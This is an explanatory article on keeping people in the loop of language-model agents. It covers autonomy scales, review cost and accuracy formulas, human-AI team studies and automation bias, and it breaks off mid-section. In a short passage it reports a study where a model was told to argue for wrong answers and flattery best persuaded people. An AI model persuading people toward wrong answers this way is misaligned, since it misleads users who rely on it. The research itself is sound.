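# Human-in-the-loop design for language-model agents

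## What it means to keep a person in the loop

Human-in-the-loop design is the practice of building an automated system so that a person takes part in its work, usually by approving, correcting or stopping what it does. Engineers faced the problem of how to involve a person in undersea vehicles, aircraft and weapons long before language models existed. The problem has returned because organisations now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, as agents that can send messages, change customer records or pay out money. A user can ignore a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but an agent may have already paid out money before anyone notices the mistake.

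### The agent and its cycle

A language-model agent (or agent) is a language model that takes actions using tools. An action is one use of a tool, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, there is no consensus on the exact definition of an agent, but agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal set by a user.

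*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent's loop, in which the model infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result and bases the following step on it. The paper distinguishes the model from the harness, the surrounding software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and can make it wait for approval. The reviewer, the person who checks, approves, corrects or stops the agent's work, takes part through the harness. A company can therefore add or remove the reviewer without changing the model.

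A hypothetical electricity company uses an agent to handle 1,000 hardship requests a day from customers who cannot pay their bills. The agent proposes a payment plan for each customer and has the access to put it into effect. Each day, 50 of the proposals are wrong, for example because the instalment is too high for the household or the plan leaves out a discount. A wrong plan costs $500. Having an employee read a proposal quickly costs $1, and having an employee make the full decision from the customer's file costs $5.

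One request passes through five stages. The first is setting the goal, which people at the company do before any customer calls, by writing instructions that define a fair plan, the lowest instalment allowed and the systems the agent may use. In the second stage, the agent plans the steps it will take, such as fetching the account, reading the income documents, estimating what the household can afford and drafting the payment plan. An employee can read and change these steps, and since they will be much the same for every customer, one careful reading may be enough for hundreds of requests. In the third stage, the agent acts. Unlike fetching an account, entering a payment plan in the billing system changes what a family owes next month, so the company can put an approval gate there, where the agent pauses until a person allows, refuses or changes the next action.

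An action may return a surprising result. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a similar case, in which a welfare system finds income records that conflict with the income an applicant declared. It recommends that the system alert a human operator and, when necessary, transfer control. An agent escalates when it decides by itself to stop and hand over a case. An employee who is watching can also interrupt at this stage without waiting for the agent to ask. The last stage is the report, in which the agent records what it did and why. A person can audit the record and reverse the plan, but by then the customer may have gone without something else to pay a wrong instalment. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also divides human feedback by when it is given, whether at set-up, during the task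 or after it.

If nobody checks, the 50 wrong plans cost $25,000 a day. A quick reading of every proposal would cost $1,000 a day, and having people decide all the requests themselves would cost $5,000. Since each wrong plan costs $500, a quick reading pays for itself once it stops two a day, so its price is a weak argument against it. The figures don't show whether the reader would stop even two, or how often an employee deciding alone would be wrong.

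### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave an early statement of the three terms. It used them to sort robotic weapons by how much a human takes part. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input.

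A human is in the loop when an agent cannot complete certain steps until a person decides; for example, a payment plan takes effect only after an employee approves it. A human is on the loop when the agent proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a bank whose system blocks suspicious transactions immediately, after which an analyst can review and reverse the block. Its example of a human out of the loop is a building's climate control, which adjusts the temperature from sensor readings. It also lists a human "in command", who sets the rules and limits in advance, as when a company decides which customer questions an AI may answer. One agent can work under several of these arrangements at once, such as when it retrieves accounts without supervision but needs a person's approval to change a bill.

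The EU expert group defined these terms differently in 2019. In its wording, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, a human in the loop means the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which the group thought "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". A human on the loop means human intervention during the system's design, plus monitoring of its operation. An override button on every payment plan could therefore put the employee in the loop under the 2019 wording, even if no plan ever waited for them, while the 2012 wording would place the same employee on the loop. Customers therefore learn rather little from a company's statement that it "keeps a human in the loop" unless the company also says which steps wait for a person, and who that person is.

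Human Rights Watch also counted weapons that met the definition of having a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

### Levels of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long used finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, traces these scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. SKYbrary, an aviation-safety library, reproduces a ten-level scale for air traffic control in which the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 2 it suggests many ways to do the task,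 at level 3 it ranks them, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person doesn't respond. Suppose the employee at the electricity company is called away for the afternoon. At level 5, the requests pile up and customers wait, whereas at level 6 every plan goes through, including the wrong ones.

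A single number for how automated a job is leaves out a good deal, because a machine can do one part entirely and another not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes that designers can set the level of automation separately for four functions, from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The electricity company's agent acquires information when it collects bills and income documents, analyses it when it estimates what the household can spare, decides when it picks a plan, and acts when it enters the plan in the billing system. If a person must approve the plan before the agent enters it, the company has automated the first three functions almost completely and kept a person only at the fourth.

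Reviewing only an agent's finished proposal is a limited check, because if the agent missed a document while collecting information, the reviewer has no sign that anything is missing. The EDPS notes that what reaches the user often reflects intermediate steps and decisions the system has already made. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can require new coordination from the operator. An employee who used to work out payment plans, for example, now judges the agent's plans, which is a different skill.

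Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers can aim for high levels of both automation and human control, rather than assume that more automation must mean less control. On that view, the company could let the agent perform all four functions and still let its staff see the whole file, correct a plan easily and undo what the agent has done.

### Five roles for the user

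The scale now most often adapted to agents describes what the person still does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, tools and computer constant.

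- Operator (level 1): the user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user asks and completes lines of code.
- Collaborator (level 2): both plan and both work. The user edits the agent's draft plan, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may have no way to edit the output or take control directly.
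- Approver (level 4): the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action. It chooses the format of the final report itself and asks for a yes, where the level 3 agent would have asked what the user wanted.
- Observer (level 5): the agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and has one control, an emergency off-switch.

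Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions available to an agent. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may be harmless even if it runs all day without supervision. IMDA draws the same distinction between autonomy and "action-space", which depends on the agent's tools and permissions. The electricity company therefore has two separate safeguards, since it can require a signature or deny the agent permission to change bills.

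Their proposed way of measuring the level fits this claim less well. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least human involvement needed to reach that rate determines the level. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends heavily on how capable it is. An agent that could reach the rate without help would score level 5 even if its developer had built it to ask before every step.

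Autonomy scales can also use the same labels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares rival scales, including one in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI, at levels 2 and 3. Feng and colleagues use the same words for the user, at levels 3 and 2. IMDA adapted their five roles into four degrees of human involvement, and in its lowest degree of autonomy the human "reviews and approves every agent action". If an employee at the hardship desk must approve every payment plan, IMDA's wording puts the agent near the bottom of the scale. But the agent has read the file, made the estimate and chosen the plan, leaving the employee only to approve it, which is closest to Feng and colleagues' level 4, one short of full autonomy. The placements differ because IMDA's scale gives more weight to how often a person must approve the agent's actions, while Feng and colleagues' gives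 more weight to how much of the thinking the person does.

Feng and colleagues' user is whoever made the request, so in their example the person who approves the report also has to live with it. At the electricity company, however, the reviewer signs plans that affect strangers. Zhu and Cai distinguish between the person who delegates the task, the person who operates the controls, and the people affected, who may be neither.

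### Augmenting a decision and replacing it

Zou and colleagues argue for agents that work with people over agents that replace them. For a single decision, this distinction can be made fairly exact. An agent augments a decision when a person makes it and, with the agent's help, makes it better than they would have alone. An agent replaces the person when its output settles the outcome and nobody's judgement affects it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, synergy, where person and AI together do better than either alone. They treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, beyond taking over when the system fails and detecting its errors.

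An employee who glances at the customer's name and clicks "approve" is hard to put in either class. They formally make the decision, since nothing happens without the click, but the plan is in substance the agent's. EDPS borrows the researcher Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. It adds that the process becomes in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Accepting an output for that reason is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself.

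The careless signer is hard to tell from the careful reviewer because both click "approve" on the 950 correct proposals. They differ only on the 50 wrong ones, and the company does not know which those are. EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. EDPS considers this a classic case of automation bias, and it may well be, but officers would also have agreed with the tool frequently if it was usually right. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what officers did when the tool was wrong.

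Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at the approver level. They note that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to earn revenue, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that earns revenue alone. Approval does change who takes the blame. Zou and colleagues consider this an advantage because a human supervisor can often be designated the responsible party. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an "illusion of human control" when it gives people the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Their view seems the stronger one for the hardship desk, at least if the employee has a few seconds per plan and no access to the file. The EDPS advises that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and build effective oversight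 on that assumption.

For the electricity company the question comes down to two rates. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. The wrong-override rate, *w*, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. If a spoiled plan costs the same $500 as one the agent got wrong, then

daily cost = cost of review + $500 × [50 × (1 − *c*) + 950 × *w*].

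An employee who spends a dollar's worth of time reading each proposal and approves them all has *c* = 0 and *w* = 0. The day costs $26,000, which is $1,000 more than having no reviewer. If the employee catches 20 of the 50 errors and wrongly overrides no good plans, the cost falls to $16,000. If the employee also wrongly overrides 19 of the 950 good plans, a wrong-override rate of 2 per cent, the cost rises to $25,500, which is $500 more than having no reviewer.

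## Dividing the work between a person and an agent

The employee who repairs 20 plans a day and spoils 19 adds almost nothing. This employee catches 40 per cent of the agent's faulty plans and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of its sound ones. How much a reviewer adds depends on these two rates and on the agent's accuracy.

### When review raises accuracy

Let *a* be the agent's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct. An output can be correct after review for two reasons: the agent got it right and the reviewer left it alone, or the agent got it wrong and the reviewer repaired it. Adding the two gives

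final accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

For the electricity company this comes to 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951. Review raises accuracy from 95 to 95.1 per cent, which is one more correct plan in every thousand.

The gain from review is (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*, which is positive only if

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs the agent produces for each wrong one. For an agent with 95 per cent accuracy it is 19, so the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the wrong-override rate. The employee's ratio is 20, which is just enough. The same employee would raise accuracy to 86.4 per cent when reviewing an agent with 80 per cent accuracy, but would lower it to 97.4 per cent when reviewing one with 99 per cent accuracy. If a company upgrades its agent and leaves the review unchanged, the review may start to lower accuracy.

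Suppose the employee ignores the agent's proposal and works out every plan from the file, with accuracy *h*. If the employee's mistakes are independent of the agent's, the employee corrects a share *h* of the agent's errors and spoils a share 1 − *h* of its correct plans. The final accuracy is then *h*, so this employee helps only if they are more accurate than the agent. A less accurate employee can still help, but only by choosing well when to overrule the agent.

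The formula counts every error equally, and a company may not want to. Let *M* be the cost of an agent's error that stays in place and *S* the cost of a correct output that the reviewer spoils. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review then pays if

*c*/*w* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*S*/*M*).

Suppose a wrong plan from the agent still costs $500, but the employee's typical mistake is to set an instalment slightly too low, which costs $100. The threshold then falls from 19 to 3.8. The employee prevents $10,000 of harm a day and causes $1,900, and the reading time costs $1,000. But if both kinds of error cost the same, reading a proposal saves on average only a thousandth of the cost of an error. Spending $1 to read a proposal is then worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $1,000, which is a reason to read the large plans and leave the small ones to the agent.

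### Augmentation without synergy

Most experiments compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, without reporting *c* and *w*. A meta-analysis pools these comparisons by putting them on a common scale, here Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a *g* of about 0.5 is medium-sized.

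*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which did not use generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is augmentation. However, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23), so there was no synergy on average.

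The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Two of the tasks described used the same experimental design and an AI with 73 per cent accuracy. People scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI at classifying pictures of birds.

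By the accuracy formula, the bird classifiers must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent. The people judging hotel reviews must have changed at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the case of the less accurate employee, who has to know when to overrule.

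The same team published a successor in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies, decide which qualified and extract the numbers, and the process repeats as new work appears. The run of 26 October covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers in English that reported experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.53 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone. In these, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with *g* = −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Since the two analyses share almost no studies, the second confirms the first fairly strongly.

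The 2026 analysis also covered moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. The most useful one for designers is the division of labour. The combination of people and AI compared more favourably with people alone (p = 0.005) and with the better of the two (p = 0.031) when each handled different sub-tasks. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was indistinguishable from zero.

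At the hardship desk, the agent picks a plan and the employee then judges the same plan, so both do the same job. If they divided the work, the agent might collect the documents and do the arithmetic, and the employee might call the customer to ask about things that aren't in the file, such as a job that ends next month.

AI helped people more where it outperformed them, mainly in tasks that required a decision. It also helped more when it gave an explanation, although explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. Crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks, gained less than other participants.

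These moderators are weaker evidence than the two averages. Vaccaro and colleagues call them exploratory because they tested each separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and could not separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. A p-value of 0.031 among many uncorrected tests is suggestive at most. An experiment that randomly assigned the division of labour would give stronger evidence.

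The average for synergy is based on fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes, which come from 54 experiments that may differ from the rest. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can mean that small studies with weaker results went unpublished. The extraction could also contain errors, since the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. An audit by another developer's agent matched 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, though it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

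Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen at a particular company. But if the electricity company's agent is more accurate than its staff, the averages are a reason not to assume, without evidence, that having staff check everything will make the decisions even more accurate.

### Choosing which cases a person decides

A company can let the agent decide some cases, have a person decide others with the agent's advice, and leave others to a person alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for dividing cases this way and tests it on fact-checking.

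In their set-up, an AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. The probabilities are calibrated, so 70 per cent of the statements rated at 70 per cent are true. An AI deciding alone calls a statement true if *x* is above one half, and it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The economists then measure *V*(*x*), the probability that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. A case should go to a person if *V*(*x*) is higher than the AI's chance of being right, and to the AI otherwise.

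The method needs only one experiment, in which people see every *x*, to predict the accuracy of many other arrangements. It assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or worded it.

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time. When the AI was completely unsure, people got 62 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for the AI. But when the AI's probability, *x*, was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to follow the AI.

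A second stage tested five arrangements on new participants. The figure for the AI alone is a calculation from its probabilities.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad ratings | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides where it is confident, and people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
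| The AI decides where it is confident, and people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% |

The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, so both people and AI contributed. Nearly all the benefit came from sending each case to whichever of the two was better placed to decide it. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they decided added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

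Participants were too confident in their own research. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29 per cent were true. The economists estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' underuse of the AI's probability would have raised it by only 0.1. An earlier study that Agarwal co-wrote found instead that radiologists trusted their own skill about the right amount but gave the AI too little weight. Paid volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how trained staff behave.

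Agarwal and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o in their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and gave it web access. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5 per cent to 13.9 per cent. Sol alone scored 86.4 per cent, and the best arrangement beat it by only 0.4 points. When people made every decision with Sol's advice, predicted accuracy was 83.0 per cent, 3.4 points below Sol alone.

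This update had no new participants and assumes that people do as well on the statements that are hard for Sol as they did on those that were hard for GPT-4o. They might do worse, because statements that are still hard for a much stronger model with web access are probably hard for people too. When the economists checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors, they found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than its score.

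The same reasoning helps the hardship desk more than a faster or cheaper reviewer would. Suppose the agent's confidence separates 800 routine requests, of which it gets 10 wrong, from 200 doubtful ones, of which it gets 40 wrong, and that the employee repairs wrong plans and spoils correct ones at the same rates in both groups. Reviewing the doubtful requests then repairs 16 plans and spoils about 3, while reviewing the routine ones repairs 4 and spoils about 16. The company would raise accuracy to 96.3 per cent by reviewing only the 200 doubtful requests, and would spend $200 on review instead of $1,000.

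The drawback is that 10 wrong plans go out unread each day. The scheme also relies on the agent being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, whether the company sorts the cases by a score or the agent escalates them itself. To check whether that still holds, an employee could take a random sample of the 800 cases and work through them from the original files.

### Dividing a single task

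Some work doesn't arrive as separate cases, so a person and an agent have to share a single task. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit an advertisement.

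People working with the agent submitted 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures 0.14 points lower. People working with the agent left 58 per cent of the writing to it, while people in human pairs left 50 per cent to their partner. Those who delegated more got better text but no better pictures, which suggests letting the agent write the text while the person chooses the pictures. However, participants decided how much to delegate, so this pattern may reflect differences in their skill.

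Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in click rate, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report. Neither a person nor the agent worked alone in the experiment, so it can't establish augmentation or synergy. The teams with an agent also produced advertisements with more similar text, a fault that a reviewer would have trouble noticing when approving one advertisement at a time.

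The news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

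*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out Anthropic's own measures, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the main results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of it. Claude models made these ratings from about 15,000 tasks in the company's records.

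Google DeepMind's figure counts code changes and Anthropic's covers many kinds of research tasks, so the two figures don't show which company relies more on people or how much the people improved the work.

Anthropic's figures illustrate how little of an agent's activity a person may see. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and IT之家 reports that the most urgent of these, about 50 or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer.

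### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

An organisation may want a person to decide even where the agent is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. In such cases the useful comparison is between a person with AI assistance and a person alone, and there is good evidence that assistance helps. Agarwal and colleagues tested arrangements without automation because society may prefer people to make the final decision. Ruling out automation lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points in their experiment, and by a predicted 3.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

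Whether a human decision is worth requiring depends on what it provides. An employee who approves every plan after a few seconds, without opening a file, does not improve accuracy. Such a review could still be worthwhile if it served another purpose.

One possible reason to require an employee's signature is accountability, which means that someone can explain a decision, answer for it and correct it. A signature gives the company someone to blame, but an employee who hasn't read the file can't explain why the plan sets the instalment at $90 instead of $60. The signature may even weaken accountability by drawing attention away from the managers who wrote the agent's instructions and set the pace of review. If nobody has time to read the files, it would be more honest to make those managers answer for the plans.

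Legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision they dislike, is a harder case. A signature can matter here because some decisions are valid only if the holder of a particular office makes them. Nominal review keeps up the appearance of such a decision by letting the customer believe that somebody considered the case. A customer who learned how short the review was would have good reason to feel cheated. A company would have a better claim to the customer's acceptance if it openly said, "Our system sets the plan, and you can ask a person to change it."

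The accuracy formula doesn't fit value judgements well, because it assumes that each plan is right or wrong. How much a family should keep for food and heating before it pays an old bill is partly a question of fairness, which people can't settle by modelling household budgets more accurately. People should answer such questions, but they can do much of this when they set the agent's goal, by writing down the minimum a household keeps. Discussing that rule carefully once is more useful than quickly approving a thousand plans that follow from it. Some cases will still need a person with the authority to depart from the rule because its writers didn't foresee them, such as a customer who supports relatives in another household.

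The right to be heard is a person's chance to put their side to someone who can change the outcome. Nominal review does not provide this, because the employee sees only the agent's proposal and the customer never speaks to anyone. Careful review of the file also falls short if the customer has no part in it. A telephone line to an employee who can open the file and change the plan would work much better. If 30 customers a day called and each call took $20 of staff time, the line would cost $600 a day, which is more than glancing at every plan for a few seconds but less than the $1,000 for reading every proposal. Employees could also correct some of the agent's errors during these calls, because customers know things about their income that no document shows. Other errors would remain, because a family that has never heard of a discount will not call to ask why its plan omits it.

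## Automation bias and why errors get through

A wrong payment plan can get past an employee in two ways. The agent may propose an instalment of $90 when the household can afford $60, and the employee accepts it even though the income documents in the file contradict it. Following wrong advice like this is an error of commission. Or the agent may overlook a discount, and the employee doesn't think of it either because nothing on the screen mentions discounts. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an error of omission.

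The employee can catch the wrong instalment by comparing the proposal with the file, but has to know what a complete plan contains to catch the missing discount. Warnings can make omissions more likely, because if the agent flags some plans as uncertain, staff may assume the others are sound.

Automation bias covers both kinds of error. Complacency, a related term, means watching an automated system less closely than its reliability justifies, usually because it has worked well so far. An employee who approves plans while answering email is complacent. Suppose another employee opens the file, works out $60 and still approves $90, assuming the system has information they lack. That employee is paying attention but shows automation bias.

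### From control rooms to cockpits

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants and on flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate their work and then ask them to watch the automation. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A common remedy is to make operators keep a log, but she noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Someone reviewing an agent's actions could likewise tick a compulsory box on an approval screen without noticing what they are approving.

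Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for checking those decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to the hardship desk, where a new proposal arrives every few minutes and only the errors are rare. The deeper problem applies better, but not completely, because an agent can be more accurate than the staff overall and still make mistakes that anyone with the file could see.

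Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

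Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. Yet they did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses to the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid.

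The students with the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Warning people that a system makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots said the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

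In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for a person's attention. Both problems occurred in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

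### Why people stop checking

One cause is that checking starts to seem pointless after a run of correct outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the later errors.

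People may trust a language model even before it has given them a run of correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Participants tended to rely on it heavily from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

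Participants resisted the unhelpful model more than the helpful one only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a helpful model that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and an unhelpful one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without it, the figures were 38 per cent for the helpful model and 48 per cent for the unhelpful one. Participants had little knowledge of their own to set against the advice, because the questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent right with two options to choose from. An employee with a customer's file is better placed to judge advice because they can check it against the file.

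The employee may get just as little feedback, however. An approved plan leaves the screen, and if the family falls behind three months later, the case may go to another team. Rare errors make this worse. Suppose an employee catches 20 of the day's 50 wrong plans and believes the other 980 plans are sound. The agent then appears to be 98 per cent accurate when it is really 95 per cent accurate, and the employee sees less reason to look for errors as they miss more of them.

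Workload adds to the problem, partly because thorough checking can take nearly as long as doing the job. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A company that gives reviewers only enough time to read an output cannot expect them to scrutinize it as carefully as if they were making the decision themselves.

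Many people suspect that fluent output causes automation bias, but there is less direct evidence for this cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident, well-written text makes the bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Jones and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that conversations with a model persuaded people more than a single line naming its answer did, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

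But a written explanation can also help people catch a model's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the US law school admission test, with advice from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. When people saw only the model's answer, they agreed with 62.5 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 27.5 per cent of its wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent. These figures imply that final accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent, though people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

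People may also check less because they feel that someone or something else is responsible. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). They answered the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been describing how they had behaved. In a follow-up with 144 students, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whether they worked alone or with a second crew member.

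This matters for companies that respond to errors by adding another signature. Two employees who each catch 40 per cent of errors would together catch 64 per cent if they worked independently, but the second signature may add nothing if each relies on the other to read the file.

### When skipping the file makes sense

Automation bias also varies with how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some reviewers may skip the file because reading it isn't worth their while. Reading a proposal pays when

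error rate × chance of detection × loss from an error > cost of reading.

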